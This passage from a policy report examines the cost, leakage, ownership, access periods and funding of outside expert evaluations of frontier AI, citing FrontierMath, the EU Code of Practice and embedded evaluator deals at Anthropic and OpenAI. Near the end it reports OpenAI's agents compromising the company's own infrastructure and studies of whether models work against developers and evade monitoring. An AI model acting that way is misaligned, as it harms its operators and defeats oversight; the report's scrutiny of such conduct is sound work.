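At $150 an hour, this costs $300,000 a year. If evaluators use the library on 12 systems a year, that comes to $25,000 per system, compared with $198,000 for grading one system in the earlier example. If each of the 25 new tasks takes 16 hours, measuring human times for them would add about $234,000 a year.

Esposito and Zhang describe the upkeep of a test as a race between wear and renewal. In terms of the number of useful tasks, their idea comes to:

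Tasks next year = tasks this year × (1 − share retired) + new tasks

If a quarter of the tasks are retired each year and 25 new ones are added, the library stays at 100. If faster progress or a leak raises the share retired to 40% and the budget stays the same, the library shrinks towards 25 ÷ 0.4, or about 63 tasks. Keeping it at 100 would then cost $480,000 a year. Esposito and Zhang also expect each replacement to become more expensive as systems improve, because fewer people will be able to write a task that is hard enough.

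METR's experience suggests that a quarter is a reasonable guess. In the ten months between the two versions of its task library, METR removed 15 of 170 tasks and revised 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, a system could cheat or the scoring was wrong. It removed fewer tasks than the example assumes, but it removed or revised four in ten.

### When tasks leak into training

Developers train models on so much text that a task can end up in the training data by accident. Trask and colleagues cite one study that found strong evidence of leaked test material in about half of the 31 models it examined, and another that found leaks inflate scores more in larger models. METR told task writers to post nothing about their tasks online, keep their files private and turn off chat history if they used ChatGPT.

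More people could leak tasks from a library than from a single writer, because testers, graders and the staff of every member evaluator see some of them. To help detect leaks, the host can put a unique string of characters in every file. If a model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on the file, but this check can miss a model trained on a copy without the string.

The host can also check for leaks by keeping some tasks in reserve, as MLCommons did, and comparing a system's results on reserve and used tasks. This works poorly for a small library. With 20 tasks in each set and a system that passes about half of them, a difference of up to 31 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Most leaks would have a smaller effect than that, so the host has to prevent them rather than rely on detecting them.

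### When the funder owns the tasks

The best-known dispute over a funder's access concerns FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Soon afterwards, OpenAI reported that its model o3 had solved 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch disclosed only after that result that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

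Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms later. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems, and all the solutions except those for a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch could test any model on the problems but needed OpenAI's written permission to give them to anyone else. Epoch had also needed permission to name its funder. It had been free to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but many of them didn't know.

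OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, according to Epoch's reply in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported its result accurately. But he wrote that Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the 50 reserved problems, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports.

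None of this shows that OpenAI misused the problems, but outsiders couldn't check, so a good score was less convincing. OpenAI's ownership would also have kept FrontierMath out of a shared library, since every new member would have needed a competitor's permission to use it. Contracts for a shared library should therefore give the host ownership of the tasks, deny funders access to any task in use, and let the host name its funders from the start.

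Withholding the solutions, as Epoch did with the 50 problems, would protect long tasks less well. A developer that knows a long task can practise it repeatedly and hire its own experts to say what a good result looks like, whereas one that knows a mathematics problem still has to solve it.

### When the tasks are wrong

FrontierMath also contained many mistakes, although expert mathematicians had written and checked it. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* put the share of problems with errors at 42%. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The removed problems included seven of the 50 in the hardest group.

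OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, and found a similar level of faults, judging about 30% of the tasks to be broken. Such audits are useful, but a developer has more reason to look for faults in tasks its own systems fail than in tasks they pass. A library should choose the tasks to audit at random and have someone other than a developer audit them.

In a safety test, a loophole lets a weak system pass, which raises a false alarm that evaluators can investigate. But a wrong answer key or an impossible instruction makes a capable system fail, and the developer can then present the failure as proof that the system is safe. Few people have a reason to question a reassuring result, so the host should investigate failures as carefully as successes.

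Mathematics problems with a single answer are also relatively easy to check. A rubric for a week-long project can be wrong in many more places, and the 80 hours in the upkeep example might not be enough to find every mistake. Sharing makes each mistake more harmful, because every member gets the same wrong result, but it also means that more people look at the task and one correction fixes it for everyone.

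### Who writes, who benefits and who cheats

A member that contributes a task pays the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a task costs $12,000 to write and is worth $4,000 to each of five evaluators. It is worth $20,000 to them together, but none of them would write it alone. The host could make each member deposit a few tasks a year, but members would be tempted to hand over worn-out ones and keep their best. It would be better for the host to charge members a fee and pay writers once a task has passed review. Five members would then pay $60,000 each for the $300,000 of upkeep.

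Developers can gain an advantage without seeing the tasks. If they know that the library tests plasmid design, for example, they can train a model on hundreds of similar exercises. Some of that training will produce real ability, which the test ought to detect, but some will teach only the format. Esposito and Zhang recommend publishing how a test is governed and how its tasks are chosen, checked and retired, while keeping the live tasks secret. Even this information helps developers a little. Occasional tasks of an unannounced type would show whether a high score carries over to unfamiliar work.

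A developer can also submit many versions of a model and publish the best result. Trask and colleagues cite a developer that tried 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the top scorer. If 27 equally good versions each have a 20% chance of passing any one of 20 tasks, the highest score will average almost 40%. On a safety test, the developer might prefer to publish the lowest score instead. The host should therefore limit the number of versions and report how many it tested.

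The host also has a bad incentive to keep old tasks so that this year's results remain comparable with last year's. Revisions can change results substantially. When METR updated its task collection and software, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time for models' abilities since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR retested 14 of its 33 models to connect the two versions, but couldn't retest some of the others because they were no longer publicly available.

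Retesting is affordable when a program scores the tasks, but with expert graders, retesting 14 models would cost about $2.8 million at the price in the earlier example. A library of expert-graded tasks could instead retest two or three models at each revision, or replace a quarter of its tasks each year and compare results on the rest. Both methods give a rougher comparison than METR's, but that is better than keeping tasks that no longer measure anything.

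### Dangerous material in one place

The rubric and sample answers for a dangerous task are often more harmful than its instructions, because the rubric lists everything an attacker has to get right and an answer that earned full marks may be a working set of directions. Open Philanthropy says evaluators need guidance on handling dangerous or classified test sets.

The risk of theft depends on how members share the library. Suppose each of five evaluators has a 2% chance of a theft each year. If all five hold a full copy, the chance that a thief gets everything is 9.6% a year. If one host with the same security holds the only copy, the chance is 2%. If the five keep separate collections, the chance of some theft is again 9.6%, but each theft exposes only a fifth of the material.

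Members should therefore send their requests to the host rather than receive copies. A single host can afford better security than five small organisations. But it's a more attractive target, so its risk may well be higher than 2%, and one theft would expose everything. For the most dangerous fields, a sensible compromise would be to share only a catalogue of each task's subject and length, and leave the rubrics and samples with the institute that wrote them. Graders would have to travel to that institute or work through its secure computers, which would make them harder to recruit.

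Enclaves don't solve this problem, because experts still have to read what the system produces. Each evaluation in the earlier example yields 100 submissions, so evaluating 12 systems a year would add 1,200. As systems improve, more submissions will contain instructions that work. The host could delete most of the dangerous ones after grading, but reviewers who later suspected a fault in a task would then have far fewer old submissions to check it against.

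## Guaranteed access: how long evaluators get and on what terms

A shared library can have tasks ready before a new system arrives, but experts can't grade anything until the system has done the work. The illustrative evaluation needs 1,320 hours of grading. Ten graders who each give 20 hours a week would take 6.6 weeks. To finish in 20 business days, or four weeks, the evaluator needs 17 graders:

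1,320 ÷ (4 weeks × 20 hours) = 16.5

If running the tasks takes the first five days, three weeks remain for grading and the number rises to 22:

1,320 ÷ (3 weeks × 20 hours) = 22

Some tasks run for longer. In the NeurIPS experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, each agent worked for six days. If a software fault forces the evaluator to repeat runs of that length, the two rounds take up 12 of the 28 calendar days, and the evaluator needs 29 graders to finish grading in the other 16.

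A standing panel doesn't guarantee speed either. With the panel of 132 described earlier, whose members each give 20 hours a month, a system waits an average of eight days and then takes 15 days to grade. Adding a week to run the tasks brings the total to 30 calendar days, while 20 business days usually span 28.

Although graders work from saved submissions, evaluators may still need access to the system during grading, because a grader may discover that a broken tool caused a failure, and then someone has to run the task again. A result that arrives after release also can't influence the decision to release. The minimum access period therefore has to cover setting up, running the tasks, at least one repeat, grading, settling disagreements and the time the developer needs to read the report. The simplest rule would give evaluators access until grading ends and bar the developer from releasing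 the system before receiving the result. The rule would also need a deadline, or a slow evaluator could delay a release indefinitely.

### Twenty business days in the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to such a rule. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (European Commission) covers developers of the most advanced models, and its drafters expected this to mean only about 5 to 15 companies. Signing is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that EU regulators will assume that a company following the Code complies with the AI Act. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

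Before releasing a model, a signatory must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The signatory's own staff must test the model for each risk, and so must qualified outside evaluators, unless one of two exemptions from outside testing applies.

One exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a model the developer can treat as a safe reference. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the older one on lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless gains, and the developer must know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. The benchmarks therefore help to decide whether outsiders test the model at all. They are a poor guide when the older model already scores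 near the maximum, because a much better model can hardly score higher. The condition about other differences should catch such cases, but only if the developer has noticed the difference.

The other exemption applies when a developer searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator. The Code suggests a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk, and justify the exemption to the AI Office.

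The same number appears in a separate rule, which requires that evaluators have enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods, so the 20 days are not mandatory. The rule covers the developer's own testing teams, and the provision on outside evaluators extends it to them. Because the time depends on the method and its novelty, a developer could argue that a familiar automated test needs only ten days, and an evaluator could argue that a new expert-graded one needs 40. Grading presumably counts as analysis, so it has to fit into the agreed period.

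The Code does not require expert-graded tasks. Question sets, benchmarks and human uplift studies are among its examples of suitable methods. Evaluations must be state of the art and include open-ended testing. An evaluator could cite these requirements to argue for long tasks, but they do not establish a right to run them.

The Code also allows for slower evaluations after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the strongest released version, to its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They can't train on the evaluators' tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. They normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. The exemption for similarly safe models applies here too.

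Ten graders could then take their 6.6 weeks. If they found that the model could do something the developer had ruled out, the developer would have to assess the risk again. But people would already be using the model, and a developer can't take back weights it has published.

### What counts as adequate access

While negotiators were still drafting the Code, Soder and Oueslati (2025) proposed outside assessment by default in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, a paper for the European policy organisation Interface. A developer would have been exempt only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. They pointed out that EU law already requires outside checks of syringes and boilers, and argued that guaranteed demand would encourage new evaluators to enter the market. The final Code has a similar search exemption, but it also exempts similarly safe models, so outside testing is less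 of a default than they wanted.

Both versions have a loophole because a developer can cause the shortage of evaluators it complains of. Qualified evaluators may turn down an offer of five days of access with no right to publish, for example. The AI Office could close the loophole by counting a search for evaluators only if the developer offered adequate time and reasonable terms.

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. One of them is "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, object that neither AEF-1 nor the Code specifies which kind of access is necessary when. They separate access to the model, information about it and time, and propose three levels:

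| Level | What evaluators get | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | They can question the model and read its output, with minimal information about it | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | They can also see some of its internal workings, with substantial information | Models with significantly greater abilities |
| AL3 | They can see all of its internal workings and retrain it, with comprehensive information | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

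AL1 access is enough to produce submissions for expert-graded tasks, provided it includes a version of the system without safeguards. Evaluators also have to know the computing budget and the tools available to the system. The framework's access periods range from no time before release to more than 20 business days, and expert-graded tasks need one of the longest, which is unusual for AL1 access. A week of AL3 access would leave no time for grading, even though the access is deeper.

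Charnock and colleagues expect longer access periods to reduce both missed dangers and false alarms, because evaluators can debug and repeat their tests. They also acknowledge that developers have to assign staff to a longer evaluation and may have to change their release schedule.

### What a US audit has to include

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, as the only AI law in the US that requires a third-party audit. The table compares the Act with the EU Code, using the developer and model thresholds in a summary by Cooley (2026), another law firm.

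| Measure | Trigger | Frequency | Minimum access period |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, before release | A new model with systemic risk, unless an exemption applies | Each such release, and again if the safety argument no longer holds | None (20 business days is an example) |
| EU Code, after release | A model on the market, unless it is similarly safe | Continuing access | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | A developer with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Yearly, from 2028 | None in the law firms' summaries |

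In Illinois, the developer has to provide all materials "reasonably necessary to complete the audit", according to Wilson Sonsini. Access therefore depends on what the auditor sets out to do. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law, Becoming First State to Mandate Independent Third-Party* (2026) describes an audit of the developer's compliance with the Act and of its internal controls, which an auditor could do entirely from documents and interviews, without running a model.

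Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a broader audit that covers models' risks and the measures against them. Even in such an audit, the auditor could probably rely on automated tests the developer had already run. The Act also requires developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. A developer that used none could presumably report that and still comply.

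The audit could still help indirectly. Developers must publish a safety framework that covers third-party evaluation, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. If a developer promised 20 business days and expert graders for every major system in its framework, the yearly audit could check whether it had kept that promise. But the Act lets developers promise less, and a company that releases several systems a year might learn of a breach only after most of them were out.

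The federal discussion draft that would license independent verification organisations takes a similar approach. According to DLA Piper, it would require large developers to hire a licensed organisation for audits. A licence alone wouldn't give that organisation any particular number of days of access.

### From less than a week to four months

Pre-release tests have often been too short for expert grading. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Grading the illustrative evaluation in one week would take 66 people, even if the tasks took no time to run.

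More recent arrangements have lasted longer. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks examining Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, then each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. If the two worked eight hours on each of the 16 business days, they had 256 hours between them, about a fifth of the grading time in the example.

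The evaluators could read OpenAI's code and documentation and talk to some of its technical staff. They had an escort on site and used devices that never left the premises.

In October Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They have company computers and office space but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) quotes the company as saying that, apart from these exceptions, its staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

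OpenAI followed in November with agreements for what it calls embedded assessments. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo will send six people for four months. If they work full time, that is about 4,000 hours, three times the grading time in the example. The team will examine four claims, including that training didn't reward models for working against their developers and that the reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable.

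Apollo's access covers only the claims, models and periods agreed with OpenAI, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can also withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property. OpenAI decides which employees may talk to Apollo, though Apollo can suggest names.

The other agreements differ in scope. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and can set its own priorities within that run. METR will also assess whether OpenAI's monitoring recognises such behaviour, but METR and OpenAI had not settled the scope of this second assessment when Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) appeared. Transluce will assess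 whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are sufficient, and plans to study in 2027 how the company uses the results to decide on a release. An expert-graded result would matter most in that decision. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

### Who decides what the public reads

Access is less useful to the public if a developer can suppress the findings. Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, said that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared that findings would reveal trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

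| Evaluator | Scale and scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Two people for three weeks, on monitoring | OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact and whose redactions the evaluators couldn't disclose |
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Narrow reviews, here of one chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
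| Anthropic, second tier | More information than the first tier | No approval needed. Anthropic can redact, and evaluators can challenge its redactions in public |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Six people with employee-like access | Similar rights to the second tier |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, on four claims | Two public reports. OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

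METR has the best terms in this table. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and can redact only information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can comment on whether a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

OpenAI may remove the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but Apollo can explain how the redaction affects them. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. These rules are much better than letting OpenAI veto findings in secret, though readers may still have to trust a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it.

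For expert-graded tests of dangerous abilities, some of that lost evidence would have stayed private anyway. No responsible evaluator would publish a working protocol for a virus or the rubric for recognising one. Readers mainly need to know which version the evaluators tested, how many runs it had, how much computing each run could use, how many graders passed the work and how long the whole evaluation took. Anthropic treats information about the computing and training behind its models as commercially sensitive. A developer could treat the computing limit for each run the same way, so a contract should state that the evaluator may always publish all five facts.

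SecureBio has the weakest rights of Anthropic's outside evaluators, even though it has the most obvious need for specialist graders. It can't publish a result without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the current review.

Publication can also come too late to help a buyer or regulator decide whether to trust a new system. The summary of METR and Redwood's pilot appeared on 22 October, more than ten weeks after the work ended. METR's reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report came out on 20 October and 5 November. Such reviews can still improve the next report.

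### What a week of delay costs

Developers have a strong reason to keep access periods short. If a new system would add $1 billion a year to a developer's revenue, each week of delay costs about $19 million, almost a hundred times the $198,000 grading bill. A competitor may also release first, and people the system would help have to wait longer for it.

But on the same figures, extra graders cost far less than the delay they prevent. Using 22 graders instead of ten cuts the grading time from 6.6 weeks to three. Training the 12 extra people for 40 hours each costs $72,000, while the 3.6 weeks saved are worth about $69 million in revenue. A developer worried about delay should therefore pay for more graders before asking for fewer days, as long as enough qualified people exist.

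Developers can also let evaluators start earlier by giving them an unfinished version. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside tests on early checkpoints, which are versions saved during development. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company said that outside assessors of its o3 model received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates.

Testing an early version gives evaluators more time, but its failure is weak evidence that a stronger final version would fail too, so a developer might even prefer to have the early version tested. The evaluators could run the full evaluation on an early version and then give the final version one run of each of the 20 tasks. Grading those 20 runs takes 264 hours, or three working days for 22 graders, and costs $39,600. If the final version succeeds in one run out of ten, the graders have an 88% chance of seeing at least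 one success. The second round can't measure small improvements, but it could overturn a claim that the system can't do the tasks.

Evaluators should also record exactly what they tested. METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on or before the first day of their visit, because the company was expanding it while they worked.

### Losing access and leaking secrets

An evaluator that doesn't need a developer's money may still need its permission to test unreleased models. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but it can't buy access to a model that the developer won't share. If a harsh report might lead to fewer days of access or a later start next time, an evaluator has a reason to soften it. The evaluator may do so without bad intent, for instance by giving the developer the benefit of the doubt on a borderline grade.

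Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, which adds to the pressure. Experts told Reuters that this raises concerns about independence. The EU Code's ban on retaliation gives some protection, but it covers only evaluators of released models and doesn't oblige a developer to invite the same organisation back. A better arrangement would guarantee an evaluator access to several future systems in advance, whatever it finds. A public body could also assign evaluators to developers, and each developer could publish which evaluators it refused and how many days of access it gave the others.

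Developers reasonably fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. Charnock and colleagues note that people who review several companies can pass on what they have learned without meaning to. With deeper access, evaluators may also be able to work out details of a model's design from the probabilities it assigns to words. Suggested safeguards include accounts that expire automatically, logs of who opened which file, access limited to what each person's job requires, and one liaison who handles all requests.

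Expert grading suits that kind of separation. A few of the evaluator's staff can run the tasks at the developer and check the logs for faults. The 22 graders need only the finished work and the relevant parts of the record, so they can work elsewhere without using the model. They would still learn roughly how good an unreleased system was, which a competitor or investor would like to know, so they would need to sign confidentiality agreements. The developer would also have to let the finished work leave its premises. Under terms like those of the OpenAI pilot, where the devices never left the premises, all 22 graders might have to travel to the developer's office.

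### The dispute over OpenAI's promise

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Researchers outside the company argue that the November agreements fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the evaluators' access is very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks talking to employees matters because they tell evaluators what they have overlooked.

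OpenAI had also dismissed three safety employees, who later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise about embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

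OpenAI disputes that picture. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said these assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, said no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI also says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally.

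The published reports don't give OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals, and the timing alone doesn't show a connection to the evaluators. The critics are right that the evaluators don't have employee-like access, because an employee doesn't normally need the company's approval to discuss work with a colleague. Mowshowitz reaches a similar conclusion but welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it and he considers the assessors credible. He thinks it may satisfy the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, without meeting Altman's stronger promise. ITPro reports that OpenAI links the programme to the accord.

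Some of the disputed restrictions matter more than others for expert grading. A virologist can grade a protocol without reading the company's Slack messages, but the people who design the tasks and run the system would benefit from talking freely to employees, who may know that the model does better with a certain tool or that a recent version has gained a new ability.

### Whether continuous access solves the time problem

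Continuous access removes several delays because the evaluator has already signed the contract, vetted its staff and learned how the developer's systems work. It can test versions during training instead of waiting for the last weeks before release. It can also catch problems that a test just before release would miss, since a developer's own staff and agents may use a powerful model for months before the public does. Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks.

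But continuous access doesn't reduce the 1,320 hours of grading. If all six members of METR's team at Anthropic graded for 40 hours a week, they would need 5.5 weeks. Six people also can't have all the expertise the grading requires in virology, chemistry and attacks on industrial control systems. They have plenty of other work too. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a team of six will spend most of its time just keeping up with the documents it can now read. This is one vendor's opinion, but the volume of a developer's internal records makes it plausible.

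The first agreements also mostly concern how models behave rather than what they can do. Apollo, METR and Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's models work against their developers and whether its tests and monitoring would reveal it. They could find that a model behaves well without learning whether it could help a novice make a weapon. METR's reviews at Anthropic come somewhat closer to testing capability, because they cover the risks of automated AI research. For a review published in 2026, METR had access to five passages left out of the public risk report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk*. That evidence lets reviewers check the developer's reasoning, but it doesn't replace having the system attempt a research project and asking researchers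 to judge the resulting paper.

Embedded evaluators could make such tests much easier to arrange. Suppose they run the 20 tasks on a version that is complete eight weeks before the planned release. The runs would take a week and ten outside graders would need another 6.6 weeks, so they would finish two business days before release. With 22 graders, the work would end four weeks before release, leaving time to repeat faulty runs and test the final version. The agreement would have to cover tests of dangerous abilities as well as alignment, give the team a version without safeguards, and guarantee notice of the release date.

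## Evaluation paid for by developers or donors

Governments buy some AI evaluations, and most of the rest depend on support from developers and donors. A developer can pay a fee for one evaluation, supply computing or model credits that let the evaluator run a model for free, or make a general grant that the evaluator can spend as it likes. Donors outside the industry can fund the evaluator's work as a whole.

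| Support | Who chooses the evaluator | Who sets the scope | Who can end the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | The developer | Both sides, in a contract | The developer, by hiring someone else next time |
| Free credits | The developer | The evaluator, for the models the credits cover | The developer, unless it has promised a fixed period |
| General grant from a developer | The developer | The evaluator | The developer, when the grant runs out |
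| Outside donations | The donor | The evaluator, within the donor's priorities and the developer's limits on access | The donor can stop the money, and the developer can stop the access |

An evaluator funded by donations doesn't need the developer's money but still depends on the developer for access. Kalkar and colleagues observe that developers control the terms whether they pay evaluators or only invite them.

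METR and Redwood, for example, took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack. But their agreement with the company covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, according to Greenblatt (2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They could not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach went or whether the company's own inquiry was sound. OpenAI also chose the period they could examine, which ended on 13 July, although its agents kept compromising the company's own infrastructure after that. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, still thinks OpenAI set an excellent precedent by handing over about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning.

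### How evaluators pay their way

METR and Apollo have nearly opposite funding rules. METR has never accepted money from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading developers. It is funded by foundations, pooled philanthropic funds, wealthy individuals and a contribution from AISI, plus a small contract to advise the EU's AI Office.

According to CNBC, METR announced roughly $71 million in commitments in August 2026, after six months of fundraising, compared with the $13.6 million it received in all of 2024. The two figures are not directly comparable, because donors may pay out a commitment over several years. If METR's donors take three years, $71 million comes to about $24 million a year, which is less than twice its 2024 income. For a staff of just under 50, that would be somewhat more than $470,000 per person per year. This looks high for a nonprofit,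 but METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains that METR has to compete on pay with the developers, where the people it needs might otherwise work.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should charge for their work, as their counterparts in older industries do. Apollo generally asks clients for the fair market price. It rejects payment that depends on the result, and it takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, outside its contracts with them.

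Apollo has a good reason to distrust grants more than fees. A fee buys a defined piece of work, so outsiders can compare the fee with the market price, while a grant can reward goodwill without anyone saying so. But after a harsh report, a developer can easily withhold the next fee, whereas it can't take back a grant it has already paid.

SecureBio and Transluce are nonprofits too, though SecureBio also has the government contracts described earlier.

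The evaluation company Vals AI raised $40 million at a valuation of $400 million, in a round led by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and its revenue has grown eightfold compared with all of 2025, according to Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation*. Its shareholders will expect it to sell more evaluations every year, which might make it less dependent on developers if it sells mainly to businesses that use AI. *Investing in Vals* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), the investor's own announcement, argues that most users want to know whether a model is getting better at what they need it for, and that public benchmarks leak into training data. But Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in developers, including xAI and Mistral, so it has a stake in some of the companies that Vals might test.

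### Free credits are worth real money

METR (2026) used roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. That is about twice the $198,000 grading bill of the illustrative evaluation and about 3% of what METR received in 2024. METR (2026) also disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*, they used the key for three weeks and consumed credits that would have been worth about $600,000. The developer had supplied those credits for free.

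In *California is deciding who may verify AI*, Stan (2026) treats the $400,000 in credits as OpenAI paying for an inquiry into its own agents. This is partly fair, since without the credits METR would have had to find the money or do a smaller analysis. But an evaluator is less tempted by credits than by cash, because it can't pay salaries with them or save them for a bad year. Credits also probably cost the developer less than their list price.

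Unlike cash, credits encourage evaluators to use the developer's own models as tools. Stan notes that METR analysed the incident with a model from the same family that had taken part in the attack. Models tend to favour their own answers when grading, and a model might also miss misconduct that resembles its own. With $400,000 in cash, the investigators could have used a competitor's model to check the analysis.

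In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR acknowledged that free use of AI companies' products and its work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship". It also relies on developers' cooperation for most of its risk assessments. Of the 22 listed in METR's *Featured Research*, 19 were partnerships with developers. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download.

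A developer could reduce the pressure by promising the same credits to every qualified evaluator for a fixed period, whatever they report. Evaluators should also publish the list price of the credits next to any fees. If each run in the illustrative evaluation used $3,000 of credits, a reader who saw only the grading fee would miss more than half the cost.

### How issuer-pays changes a verdict

Under issuer-pays, an evaluator that hopes for repeat business may be tempted to shade its report, especially if outsiders have trouble recognising a favourable verdict that the work didn't deserve. It gains from doing so when:

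p × V > d × L

Here p is how much an honest but unwelcome report raises the chance of losing the client, V is the expected profit from that client's future work, d is the chance that someone exposes the shading, and L is what exposure would cost. The earlier example of a contractor had a p of 0.25 and a V of $480,000, so the left side is $120,000. If exposure would cost the evaluator $2 million in lost business, shading pays as long as the chance of exposure is below 6%:

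$120,000 ÷ $2,000,000 = 0.06

Few evaluators would make this calculation deliberately, so the pressure is more likely to affect small decisions, such as which graders to recruit, whether to accept the developer's explanation of a borderline result, or whether to drop a task the developer disputes.

Developers can also get favourable verdicts from honest evaluators by choosing among them. Suppose evaluators' scores for the same system have a standard deviation of five percentage points because some evaluators are stricter than others. A developer that tries three evaluators and keeps the one that gives the highest score gains about four points on average.

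A developer wants generous grades on a test of office work, but strict ones on a test of whether its model can plan a biological attack, because every failed answer supports its claim that the model can't. On the second kind of test, an evaluator can please the developer by grading strictly, which looks like rigour to an outsider. Even honest experts struggle to decide how strict to be, as AISI's petunia task showed.

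### Why expert grades hide a bias

When a program scores the answers, anyone with the program and the saved answers can rerun it and find even a single altered verdict, but expert grading is less repeatable.

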